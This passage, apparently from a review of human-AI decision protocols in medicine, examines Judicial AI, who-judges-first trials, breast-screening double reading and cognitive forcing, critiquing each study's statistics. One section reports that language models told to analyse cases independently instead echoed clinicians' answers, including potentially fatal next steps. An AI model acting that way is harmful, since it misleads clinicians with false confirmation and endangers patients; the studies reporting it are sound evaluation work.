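Cabitza and colleagues had eight spine surgeons and eight musculoskeletal radiologists each read 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty, giving 288 pairs of first and final answers. The main question was whether withholding a recommendation would make clinicians less accurate. A non-inferiority test showed that their accuracy with the maps was not worse than without them by more than a tolerated margin (p < .001). Fregosi's summary does not give the size of that margin.

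Experienced clinicians became more accurate (p = .045). Fregosi reports a Glass's delta of 0.99, meaning that average accuracy rose by about one standard deviation of the baseline scores. The practical size of that gain depends on how much the clinicians' baseline accuracy varied. Among the specialists in *Never tell me the odds*, who also read 18 spine X-rays, unaided accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With a similar spread here, the gain would be one or two more correct answers out of 18.

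The evidence for that gain is also weaker than the effect size suggests. Its 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 1.47, and an interval that far from zero would normally go with a p-value below .001, so the interval and the reported .045 probably come from different calculations. The paper's abstract also reports the significant improvement for complex cases among experienced users, while Fregosi's summary reports it for experienced clinicians in general. A p-value just under .05 in one subgroup of a 16-person study is a reason to run a larger study, and the researchers describe theirs as exploratory.

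The abstract also reports "an overall accuracy increase of 0.24" without a unit. If this meant 24 percentage points, the clinicians would have given about 69 more right answers out of 288. That would be a remarkable improvement for any display, and it would be odd to present it mainly as evidence that accuracy did not fall. The figure seems more likely to be a standardised effect size. The abstract does not confirm this, but it also does not give enough information to justify quoting the figure as a 24-point gain.

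Less experienced clinicians became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that interpreting two explanations may have overloaded them. This is plausible, but a significant result in one small group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups responded differently.

Across all the clinicians, confidence rose most in complex cases (p = .034). The summaries do not separate confidence in right answers from confidence in wrong ones, so it is unclear whether this rise was an improvement. Seeing a persuasive argument against one's diagnosis ought to reduce confidence at least some of the time. But a clinician who dismisses the opposing map and is reassured by the supporting one would become more confident whether she was right or wrong.

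Fregosi reports that 57% of participants rated the maps as useful, significantly above chance (p = .015). But 57% of 16 people is about nine, and a split of nine to seven could easily be due to chance. The p-value fits 57% of the 288 individual cases much better. If the clinicians rated usefulness after each X-ray, as they did in *Never tell me the odds*, they found the maps unhelpful about 43% of the time.

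### How much could come from looking twice?

The experiment by Cabitza and colleagues had no group that received a single recommendation, so it cannot show whether Judicial AI works better than conventional advice. It also had no group that looked at each X-ray again without the maps, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

The published summaries do not report a measure of overreliance either. The usual definition does not apply because the AI makes no recommendation. The nearest equivalent would be the share of correct first answers that clinicians changed after seeing the maps. This would be more informative than a change in average accuracy, and the researchers collected the answers needed to calculate it.

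*Never tell me the odds* reports a study of a forerunner of Judicial AI with 16 orthopaedists, ten of them spine specialists and six residents. After each orthopaedist recorded an initial diagnosis, the software retrieved three similar X-rays from its archive, each with its correct diagnosis. Two had the same diagnosis as the orthopaedist's initial one, and the third had the opposite diagnosis. The paper calls these "pro-hoc" explanations because they take the place of a recommendation.

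| First answer | Final answer | Number of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not significant (p = .53). The orthopaedists corrected 18% of their wrong answers and abandoned 2.2% of their right ones. Because they started with about 3.7 times as many right answers as wrong ones, accuracy would have fallen unless the correction rate was at least 3.7 times the loss rate. It was about eight times as high. This mildly supports the idea that people who see both sides can tell which is right. However, if changes were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as the observed 11 corrections to 5 losses would still occur about one time in five. A second look without the archive might also have produced the same pattern.

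The number of changes was small because two of the three retrieved X-rays always supported the orthopaedist's first answer. Judicial AI avoids this imbalance by showing one map for each answer, so it may lead to more changes of mind, both good and bad.

Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the residents did. The specialists had started with lower accuracy, at 76% compared with 83%, and so had more errors to correct. The paper estimates that the system helped specialists avoid one mistake in every six decisions, a figure that comes from a formula for converting a standardised difference in average scores into a number of decisions. It cannot be a literal count, because it would mean 30 avoided mistakes in the specialists' 180 decisions, and specialists and residents together corrected only 11. Over the whole experiment, there was one fewer error for every 48 decisions.

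Residents rated the similar cases as more useful than specialists did, even though no resident improved. As with the written explanations in Kayser and colleagues' study, people's opinions of the display poorly predicted how it affected them.

The apparent advantage for experienced clinicians did not hold when the Milan researchers used similar cases in an AI-first protocol. Sixteen orthopaedists saw the AI's diagnosis and a heat map, then two similar X-rays to which the AI had given the same diagnosis, one correctly and one incorrectly. The pair was meant to make them consider whether to trust the AI this time. They changed about 4% of their decisions, more often for the worse, and the harmful changes came disproportionately from the more experienced clinicians. The overall fall in accuracy was small and not significant, but the results are a reason not to assume that experts will make good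 use of every form of conflicting evidence.

### One system that disagrees with itself, or two that disagree

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza plan an experiment that adds the missing comparison with a single recommendation. It also compares one system that argues for both diagnoses (the "Alternative" version) with two systems that argue for one each (the "Antagonist" version), to test whether the apparent source of the disagreement matters. Fregosi expects people to take two opposed systems more seriously because they resemble two specialists who disagree, while a system that contradicts itself may look unreliable.

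The plan was to recruit at least 50 medical students and clinicians from the University of Milan. The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and include symptoms, medical history and laboratory results, so the task is closer to diagnosing the breathless man than to reading a single X-ray. A clinician on the team chose the most plausible wrong diagnosis for each case.

Fregosi predicts that participants will be more accurate with a single recommendation, because it is less ambiguous and takes less mental effort. She also predicts that the two-sided versions may leave them more confident in their final answers. If both predictions came true, clinicians using Judicial AI would be wrong more often and more confident, which would be hard to justify in a hospital. The case for the protocol would then depend on benefits that take longer to appear, such as keeping diagnostic skills.

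The simulated recommendations are right in four of the five cases that each participant sees in that format, so someone who accepts every recommendation will score 80%. In the two-sided format, a participant who cannot tell which argument is right will score about 50%. Because each participant sees only one wrong recommendation, any estimate of overreliance will depend heavily on how convincing that recommendation is.

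In Fregosi's account of the procedure, participants also choose between two diagnoses in every case, whichever format they see. This isolates the effect of the arguments well, since everyone has the alternative available. But it makes a single recommendation safer than it would be in practice, because a participant who rejects a wrong diagnosis has only the right one left. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, by contrast, often replaced GPT-4's wrong answer with another wrong answer. The right diagnosis is also always on the screen, which no real system can guarantee.

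Participants always see the single recommendations first, and the two formats use different cases, so either practice or an easier set of cases could explain a difference between the formats. Fregosi and colleagues ask participants to rate each case's complexity, which will help, but rotating the cases between formats would be better. The comparison between one system and two is more reliable because the researchers assign participants to those versions at random. They do not appear to have published results yet.

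The 2024 plan by Fregosi and Cabitza has a stronger design but is not about medicine. Participants classify 30 sentences from social media as hate speech or not. Each records a first answer, then sees either the system's classification or two opposing arguments, depending on random assignment, and answers again. Half of those who see the arguments get them in reverse order, in case people favour whichever they read first. Because both groups classify the same sentences and answer twice, the researchers could measure how often people abandon right answers under each protocol. One weakness is that the single classification comes without an explanation, so a difference between the groups could come from seeing any reasons at all rather than from seeing reasons on both sides.

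### Whether the decision still feels like one's own

Both plans give as much attention to the sense of agency as to accuracy. The sense of agency is a person's feeling that a decision and its consequences are their own. A doctor can accept a correct recommendation and still feel that the software made the diagnosis. Fregosi and colleagues argue that this matters in medicine because clinicians must be able to justify their decisions and take responsibility for them. They expect a single authoritative recommendation to weaken the sense of agency and two competing arguments to preserve it.

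The researchers found no validated scale for measuring agency in this setting, so they wrote one. It has 22 statements, which participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) or mark as not applicable. Nine statements are about influence, such as whether the system restricted the participant's freedom to choose. Seven are about ownership, including whether the decisions reflected the participant's own knowledge. Six are about responsibility, such as willingness to defend the decisions to an outside reviewer.

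Some of the statements may not suit the comparison. Several refer to the system's "advice" or "recommendations", which a Judicial system does not give, so people who saw two-sided displays could report less influence simply because the wording doesn't apply to them. In another statement, being led to question one's own judgement counts as a sign of influence, in a section meant to measure feeling steered or constrained. But frictional AI is meant to make clinicians question their judgement, so a display that did this would look worse on the scale.

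One of the ownership statements is about whether the participant would have reached much the same decisions without the system, which participants may not know. Researchers could check this with a human-first protocol by comparing participants' first and final diagnoses, but the planned experiment records only a final one. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that asking the questions twice, once after each format, may also change how participants think about their role.

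A stronger sense of agency would not by itself show that clinicians were deferring less. A doctor could choose between two persuasive arguments, pick the wrong one and feel the decision was entirely hers. The responsibility statements are even weaker evidence of behaviour, because the participants are judging fictional patients and nobody will hold them to account. The scale could still show whether clinicians find a protocol tolerable, which would affect whether they use it.

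### Objections and conflicting evidence

Judicial AI produces a conflict in every case, even when one answer is obviously right. "Dissenting explanations", an idea from Reingold and others that Fregosi and colleagues cite as related, can draw on real disagreement. When two models of similar overall accuracy disagree on a case, the user sees both predictions and the reasons for each. The advantage over perorative explanations is that disagreement between two good models is some evidence that the case is difficult. Reingold and others tested the idea on people trying to identify deceptive reviews and found that it reduced overreliance without lowering overall accuracy. Spotting a fake review requires no medical training, so the result is weak evidence of how a specialist would respond to a second model.

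The "reflection machines" that Haselager and others proposed for medical decision support raise counterarguments to the user's initial judgement. For the breathless man, the machine might point out his swollen ankles if the doctor wrote "pneumonia", or his fever if she wrote "heart failure". The first objection would help her, but the second could mislead her. An experienced doctor's first answer is usually right, so a machine that objected every time would mostly object to correct diagnoses. Limiting objections to cases where a model's diagnosis differs from hers would reduce this problem, but she might then treat an objection as a recommendation to change her answer.

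Evaluative AI neither forces disagreement nor gives a recommendation, but there is little evidence on whether it improves clinicians' decisions. Le and colleagues got promising results when they compared it with recommendations, but they used general decision tasks and did not test it in clinics. Eleven hospital radiologists in Ticino, Switzerland, tried a similar design on MRI scans. Each used two prototypes, in an order that varied between radiologists. One prototype gave a single diagnosis to accept or reject. The other offered three or four possible diagnoses and showed supporting evidence and example images for any the radiologist selected.

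The study mainly measured how willing the radiologists were to use each prototype, and how useful and easy to use they expected it to be. These outcomes can show whether the design suits the way radiologists work, but not whether it protects them from wrong advice. Disagreeing also took more work with the single recommendation, because radiologists who rejected it had to supply another diagnosis. The second prototype presented evidence for each option, whereas Miller's proposal also includes evidence against it, which may be the part most likely to change a doctor's mind.

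*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows more clearly how people behave when parts of the same system conflict, although its participants were not clinicians. They were 240 adults in Germany and Austria with non-professional experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, had assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. A medical equivalent would be a system that diagnosed pneumonia overall while showing that the X-ray pointed to pneumonia and the blood tests to heart failure.

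When the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, showing this made people more likely to accept the combined advice, whether or not it was right. When the two verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict did not detectably change people's decisions. Across all the cars, showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

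This may be weaker evidence than it seems against displays that rely on disagreement to make people think, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. People were therefore wrong to be reassured by agreement, and they lost nothing by ignoring conflict. In ordinary use, conflicting evidence may well mean the answer is less reliable, and people might learn to take notice of it if they saw how the cases turned out.

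The display also differed from Judicial AI by keeping an overall recommendation, so participants who saw a conflict could accept the combined verdict without resolving it. A clinician with two opposing maps has no combined verdict to accept. The paper proposes showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, telling users what a conflict implies about reliability, and explaining the conflict itself instead of giving each side's case. For the breathless man, that would mean explaining why the X-ray and the blood tests point to different diagnoses, which two persuasive arguments might not do.

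## Experiments on who judges first

In judicial AI, the clinician must commit to an answer before the software shows her anything. She may still anchor on her own answer. Experiments from 2015 to 2023 mostly did not favour human-first protocols.

### Early suggestions and late ones

Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, asked 297 general practitioners to diagnose nine simulated patients. Every GP read a short introduction to each case and could then request more information. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before requesting anything. Another group gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of other diagnoses they could not yet rule out. The rest had no help. Accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher with the early list than with no help, while the late list made no significant difference.

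Supporters of human-first protocols recommend letting the doctor think and then challenging her, which is roughly what the late list did. Its weak effect fits the idea that doctors defend an answer once they have given it. The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 31% and the late list by 10%, but the margins of error overlap heavily, so the trial doesn't establish that early lists are better than late ones. An early list of possibilities is also less likely to mislead than a single wrong recommendation.

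*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first seems to have made the radiologists more attached to that answer, and there was no sign that it made them better at judging the AI's advice.

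The Milan group behind Judicial AI had found an advantage for the opposite order, with the AI judging first. In *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (2023), Cabitza and colleagues tested several protocols with 12 radiologists reading knee scans and 44 people reading electrocardiograms. AI-first protocols were more accurate than human-first ones and than either the people or the AI alone. The larger experiment by Xu and colleagues, with members of the public and primary care physicians, found no detectable difference in final accuracy between the two orders.

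### Seventy physicians and a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They used written instructions to set up GPT-4 to work with a physician on a diagnosis, without retraining it. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

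For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. They then chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps, such as tests to order. Graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from. The final diagnosis and next steps accounted for only 4 of those points, so a score of 85% does not mean that a physician diagnosed 85% of patients correctly.

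In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the human-first group, physicians first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It gave its own analysis, followed by a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, which from the AI and which from both, with a short critique of each. Physicians could question the system before keeping or changing their answers.

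If the breathless man's doctor had written "pneumonia" and the system had suggested heart failure, the table might have listed the fever as evidence for her diagnosis and the swollen ankles as evidence against it. This is close to a contrastive explanation with the clinician's own answer as the foil, although the system also criticised its own suggestions.

| | Conventional resources | Human-first | AI-first | AI alone |
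|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43 | The same 43 | 27 | – |
| Cases scored | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |

The trial had no separate group that worked without AI. The 75% is the human-first group's average score before consulting the system. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore compares the same physicians before and after, and some of it may come from thinking about the case twice. The AI-first group's 10-point lead over conventional resources is limited because it compares two different sets of physicians, and the trial did not measure how well the AI-first group would have done without AI.

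After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the human-first group (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6; p = 0.22). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Given the interval, a large advantage for human-first is unlikely with this system and these cases, but AI-first could be better by a useful amount or no better at all.

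The gap was wider on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher on these (p = 0.026), or about a third of a mark out of 4. On the rest of the answer, the groups differed by only 0.4 points. The actionable result matters more to patients than the overall score, but it was one of several secondary outcomes. The statistical test also treated each case as independent, even though most physicians contributed more than one case.

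The researchers also randomised sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals. The 27 AI-first physicians could have come from as few as six sessions, so the groups were more likely to differ by chance. For example, 56% of the AI-first physicians and 35% of the human-first physicians worked at the same Boston hospital.

The groups' procedures differed in more than the order of judgment. Human-first physicians saw the comparison table automatically, while AI-first physicians could choose whether to see it. In about 10% of human-first cases, the system failed to produce the table. Six human-first physicians also did not follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. The researchers rightly kept these physicians in the main analysis, but the intended human-first protocol might have done somewhat better than the one they tested.

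### What physicians changed

Physicians in the human-first group recorded one answer before seeing the AI's output and one after, so the trial shows how the AI changed their decisions. Their actionable scores rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The rises were also larger, totalling 102 marks compared with 13 for the falls. Physicians already had full marks in 61 cases before they saw the AI's output, so their scores could have risen in at most 85. They rose in about three fifths of those.

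The 12 falls in score are the trial's closest measure of overreliance. The measure is imperfect because a physician could lose a mark by changing the next step while keeping the right diagnosis, and the paper doesn't report how often the AI's advice was wrong in these cases. AI-first physicians recorded no earlier answer, so we can't tell how many of them would have scored higher without the AI. Their average was better, but the AI could still have caused more errors in their group than in the other if it also prevented enough additional errors to outweigh them.

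Some physicians who saw the AI's analysis first still checked it. In one AI-first case, the system described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as having a fever. The physician pointed out that the case description did not mention a fever, and the system corrected the mistake. AI-first physicians were also more likely to continue the conversation. In that group, 11% entered nothing beyond the required text, compared with 33% of the human-first group. The 14 human-first physicians who entered nothing more all still changed something in their answers, so not continuing the conversation did not mean ignoring the advice.

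Physicians' opinions of the system were similar for both orders. About 95% of each group said they would use it in their daily work, and nearly all agreed that its recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. The volunteers may have been unusually keen on AI, since 91% were open to using it for complex clinical reasoning before they started.

An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and others used the same cases and scoring but gave physicians an ordinary version of the language model, which did not significantly improve their scores. The collaborative design may explain Everett and colleagues' better results, as they argue, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI, with 8% using it for the first time compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The AI-first group did at least as well as the human-first group even though the comparison table was optional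 for them, which gives reason to doubt that the table produced most of the gain. Another group with an ordinary chatbot would have helped to identify the cause.

### The software can anchor too

The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but during the sessions the facilitator noticed that its analysis often resembled what the physician had just pasted in. To check whether the AI had followed the instruction, the researchers compared its output in 29 human-first and 29 AI-first cases, all from the same two vignettes, with the human-first physicians' initial answers.

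All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the human-first cases, but in only 3% of the AI-first cases. The 3% is how often the AI produced the same diagnoses without having seen them, because its lists were compared with those of physicians from the other group. For next steps, complete overlap occurred in 52% of human-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The sample is small, and another language model judged whether two diagnoses matched, but the difference in diagnoses, 14 cases to one, is hard to attribute to chance.

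This weakens the argument that a human-first protocol makes agreement between clinician and AI more informative. Suppose the breathless man's doctor writes "pneumonia" and the AI includes pneumonia partly because she did. She may take its agreement as independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her own answer. The AI can also suggest fewer new diagnoses, because it listed only five. If three came from the physician, at most two could be ones she had not considered.

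Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on a larger scale with 21 versions of eight language models. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and simulated the clinician. Each model analysed every case alone, then with notes from an expert whose list of diagnoses included the right one, and then with misleading notes that omitted it. Whenever a model had notes, the researchers still instructed it to do its own analysis.

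With the expert's notes, the share of simulations in which the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The models' lists also included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. However, the expert had already named the right diagnosis, so a model could improve its score by copying it, which would be of little use to a clinician who already had the answer.

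The misleading notes are a better guide to how useful the AI would be to a clinician who needs help. They reduced how often the models listed the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without step-by-step reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. More reasoning did not consistently help the Claude models, so a hospital would have to test the model and settings it planned to use.

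In the invented example of 100 patients, the clinician is wrong in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of those. If seeing her wrong answer lowered the AI's accuracy by 30 points, it would be right in only 11 of them. With the same relative AI reliance of 0.6, she would correct about 7 errors, down from 12. Seeing her right answers would help the AI agree with them, but this could save at most the 3 right answers she had been losing to wrong advice. Her total of correct answers would fall from 79 to 77 or less, even though the AI would agree with her more often.

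Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. The misleading notes included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, and clinicians rated how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps in the most serious category, those that could lead to death. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. The models might have proposed some of these steps without seeing the notes, so the percentages do not measure copying alone. However, GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps was 34 percentage points higher than in its unaided plans.

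To limit the harm from misleading notes, Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that it recommended in more than half of the runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated, from 32.1% to 5.3%. They also found that telling the model the clinician was uncertain restored much of the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good notes.

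For a human-first protocol, a simpler safeguard is to have the software analyse the case and store its answer before it receives the clinician's. The clinician would still see that answer only after recording her own. An image classifier doesn't need this safeguard if the scan is its only input. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians pasted in the case and their answers together, and the model did not reliably follow an instruction to analyse the case independently. Part of the 8.9-point gap between the groups may therefore reflect worse advice in the human-first group rather than a difference in how physicians think. The trial cannot show how much, because the researchers did not score the AI's own output in that group.

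### A first opinion from a colleague or a machine

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If software replaces the first, the second radiologist still sees another reader's opinion, but it comes from a machine instead of a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether this change in source affects how the radiologist treats the opinion.

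Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, the researchers randomly chose whether the second reader would see marks made by a commercial AI or by one of five other radiologists. They also randomly chose whether to reveal who had made the marks. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance didn't show whether they came from the AI or a radiologist. The second reader could accept, remove or add marks, and made the final decision. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

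This design can show whether the same opinion influences a reader more when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person, as people who worry about automation bias would expect. It does not test a human-first protocol, because the second reader never recorded her own answer before seeing the marks.

| | AI as first reader | Radiologist as first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first reader alone | 74.0% | 84.5% |
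| Accuracy of the final decision | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Cancers the first reader caught | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Cancers caught in the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first than when a radiologist did (p = 0.028). This is not surprising, since the researchers had set the AI to catch about as many cancers as the radiologists did, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms. The second readers corrected many of the AI's mistakes. Accuracy rose by nearly 7 points between the AI's reading and the final decision, compared with half a point when a radiologist had read first.

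To separate radiologists' behaviour from the AI's lower accuracy, Sossavi and colleagues compared AI-first and human-first cases in which the first opinion was equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14). Doubling the odds does not double the probability, although Sossavi and colleagues describe radiologists as twice as likely to overturn a wrong AI opinion as a wrong human one. If radiologists overturned 20% of wrong human opinions, for example, this odds ratio would mean they overturned about 35% of wrong AI opinions.

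The researchers interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers removed 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, which radiologists readily recognise, but only 21% of its false alarms about benign masses. If human first readers made fewer obvious mistakes, second readers would overturn more AI errors even if they treated both sources alike. The analysis accounted for whether the first opinion was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was.

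Greater scrutiny would also have risked dismissing more real cancers. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the AI. They knew the mark was the AI's in seven of these cases but not in the other six. These dismissals help to explain why double reading raised the share of cancers caught by over 6 percentage points when a radiologist read first, but by less than 2 when the AI did. Removing false alarms spares healthy women further tests, but dismissing a cancer is a much worse mistake than leaving a false alarm in place, so a measure of accuracy that counts the two errors equally will understate the harm.

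Revealing the first reader's identity seems to have helped second readers correct errors. They corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had gone first and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). Both percentages are of all readings, including those with no error to correct. They also combine AI and human first readers, so they do not show that knowing the first reader was an AI made people more careful.

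The results don't support the fear that radiologists defer to a machine more readily than to a colleague. But these readers had seen a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, and had practised on ten cases. The high number of cancers may also have made them more alert than in ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer. A radiologist who has gone weeks without seeing the AI miss anything might treat its marks differently.

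### Help from the start or a check at the end

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, compared the two orders on a long, repetitive task. Eight professional sleep scorers searched overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. In two sessions, the scorers saw an AI's suggestions from the start. In another two, they marked the recording alone, then reviewed it with the AI's suggestions as a quality check. One session of each kind also included explanations of the suggestions.

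The timing of the help had no significant overall effect on how well the scorers' marks matched the reference marks (p = 0.46). Explanations helped during the final check, when scores relative to the AI's own were about 30% higher with them than without. They made little difference when help was available from the start.

The final check did better on the total number of arousals, which doctors use to judge how disturbed a patient's sleep is. Scorers usually counted too few, but their undercount was about 24 percentage points smaller with a final check than with help from the start (p = 0.023). This is the clearest result in favour of a human-first protocol among these experiments, but it has a fairly mechanical explanation. The AI tended to suggest too many arousals, and during the final check scorers added many of its suggestions and hardly ever removed a mark of their own. Adding events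 brings an undercount closer to the right total, even if some of the additions are wrong.

Many of the additions may well have been wrong. Kraft and colleagues also compared the marks with a consensus of nine experts. The final check raised the share of consensus arousals that scorers found from 69% to 84%, but lowered the share of their marks that matched the consensus from 51% to 44%. A score that combines the two was 0.57 both before and after. The researchers conclude that scorers generally could not tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. The timing comparison used a different reference, the clinical marks from the AI's training dataset, so a better match partly means that scorers had moved closer to the AI's style.

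Each combination of timing and explanation also used a different patient's recording. All eight scorers saw the same four recordings in varying order, with each recording tied to the same condition, so if one patient's arousals were easier to count, that difference would look like an effect of the protocol. The researchers chose recordings on which the AI performed fairly similarly and adjusted for its performance on each, but this cannot remove the problem. Swapping the recordings between conditions for half the scorers would have been better.

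The final check took about twice as long as help from the start. With explanations, the median was 66 minutes against 36, and without them it was 38 against 18. Six of the eight scorers preferred help from the start, though one of them warned that it might tempt newcomers.

At least one experienced scorer deferred to the AI almost entirely. In the session that showed unexplained suggestions from the start, this person looked only at the places the AI had marked, accepted nearly all of the suggestions and finished in five minutes. The resulting count was the most accurate in that session because the AI happened to do well on that recording. A scorer working this way would miss every arousal that the AI failed to mark, and a hospital that judged its staff by their total counts would have no reason to notice.

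### When each order wins

Much of the disagreement between these experiments makes sense if order mainly affects how willing people are to accept advice. Compared with human-first, an AI-first protocol should then raise adherence to both right and wrong advice. It produces more correct answers when

A × (rise in adherence to right advice) > H × (rise in adherence to wrong advice)

where A is the number of cases that only the AI would get right and H is the number that only the clinician would get right.

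A hospital that considers one kind of error worse than the other can weight the two sides accordingly.

Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists agreed less with the AI when they recorded their own answer first, whether the AI was right or wrong. If agreement falls by about the same amount in both cases, whichever is more accurate, the AI or the clinician, should go first, as in the earlier invented example. The results of Everett and colleagues fit this rule, since the AI alone scored 87%, physicians without it scored 75%, and AI-first did slightly better than human-first. But worse advice in the human-first group could also explain these results, so they support the rule only weakly.

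The rule can fail in either direction. If judging a case first makes clinicians better at recognising bad advice, showing the AI's advice first will raise adherence to wrong advice more than to right advice. Having clinicians judge first can then lead to better decisions even when the AI is somewhat more accurate than they are. None of these experiments clearly shows that judging first improves recognition of bad advice, but few could have detected it. A test would need enough wrong advice in both groups, and a third group without AI to show how many errors participants would have made anyway.

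To choose whether the clinician or the AI should judge first, a hospital has to know how accurate the AI is on its own patients, and always showing the AI's answer first makes this harder to monitor. If a new scanner made the software less reliable, clinicians might start making the same errors, and their continued agreement with it would hide the problem. Asking clinicians to answer independently in a random sample of cases would let the hospital keep comparing their answers with the AI's without slowing down every decision. In Everett and colleagues' trial, human-first cases took about a minute longer on average, or a minute and a half once the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions.

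Trainees need practice at reaching a diagnosis, which is a separate argument for human-first. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, recommend that medical students write down and justify their possible diagnoses before consulting an AI, then compare their answers with the AI's. They acknowledge that the harms they fear from consulting the AI first have not been established. But scoring a few points lower on practice cases harms nobody, so even a modest gain in skill could justify the less accurate human-first order.

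When physicians receive all the findings at once in a written case, the experiment cannot show whether early advice leads to a better examination. In the study by Kostopoulou and colleagues, GPs chose what information to request, and early suggestions improved their accuracy without detectably changing the information they requested. However, the patients were simulated, and asking a computer for another finding is much easier than examining a real patient again.

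## Experiments that add a step before acceptance

Asking clinicians to record their own answer first is one form of cognitive forcing. Researchers have tried other steps, including a compulsory wait, a set of images to compare and a reminder of who is responsible. Medicine already had similar methods, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They argued that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general impression of how good the system is. If so, improving an explanation will have little effect unless something makes people read it.

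### Three ways to interrupt a decision

In an online experiment, 199 US adults looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, and then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

Two ordinary displays showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Three forcing designs held them back:

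- On demand: participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- Wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- Update: participants gave their own answer, saw the suggestion and could then change their answer.

| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
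| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient and replacement both right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right, which offset most of the gain on meals where it was wrong. At those rates, forcing helps only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time. If the AI were right in 95 of 100 decisions, forcing would gain about one correct answer and lose about five. These estimates are rough because the overall averages did not differ significantly.

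The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence that writing down an answer helped more than waiting did.

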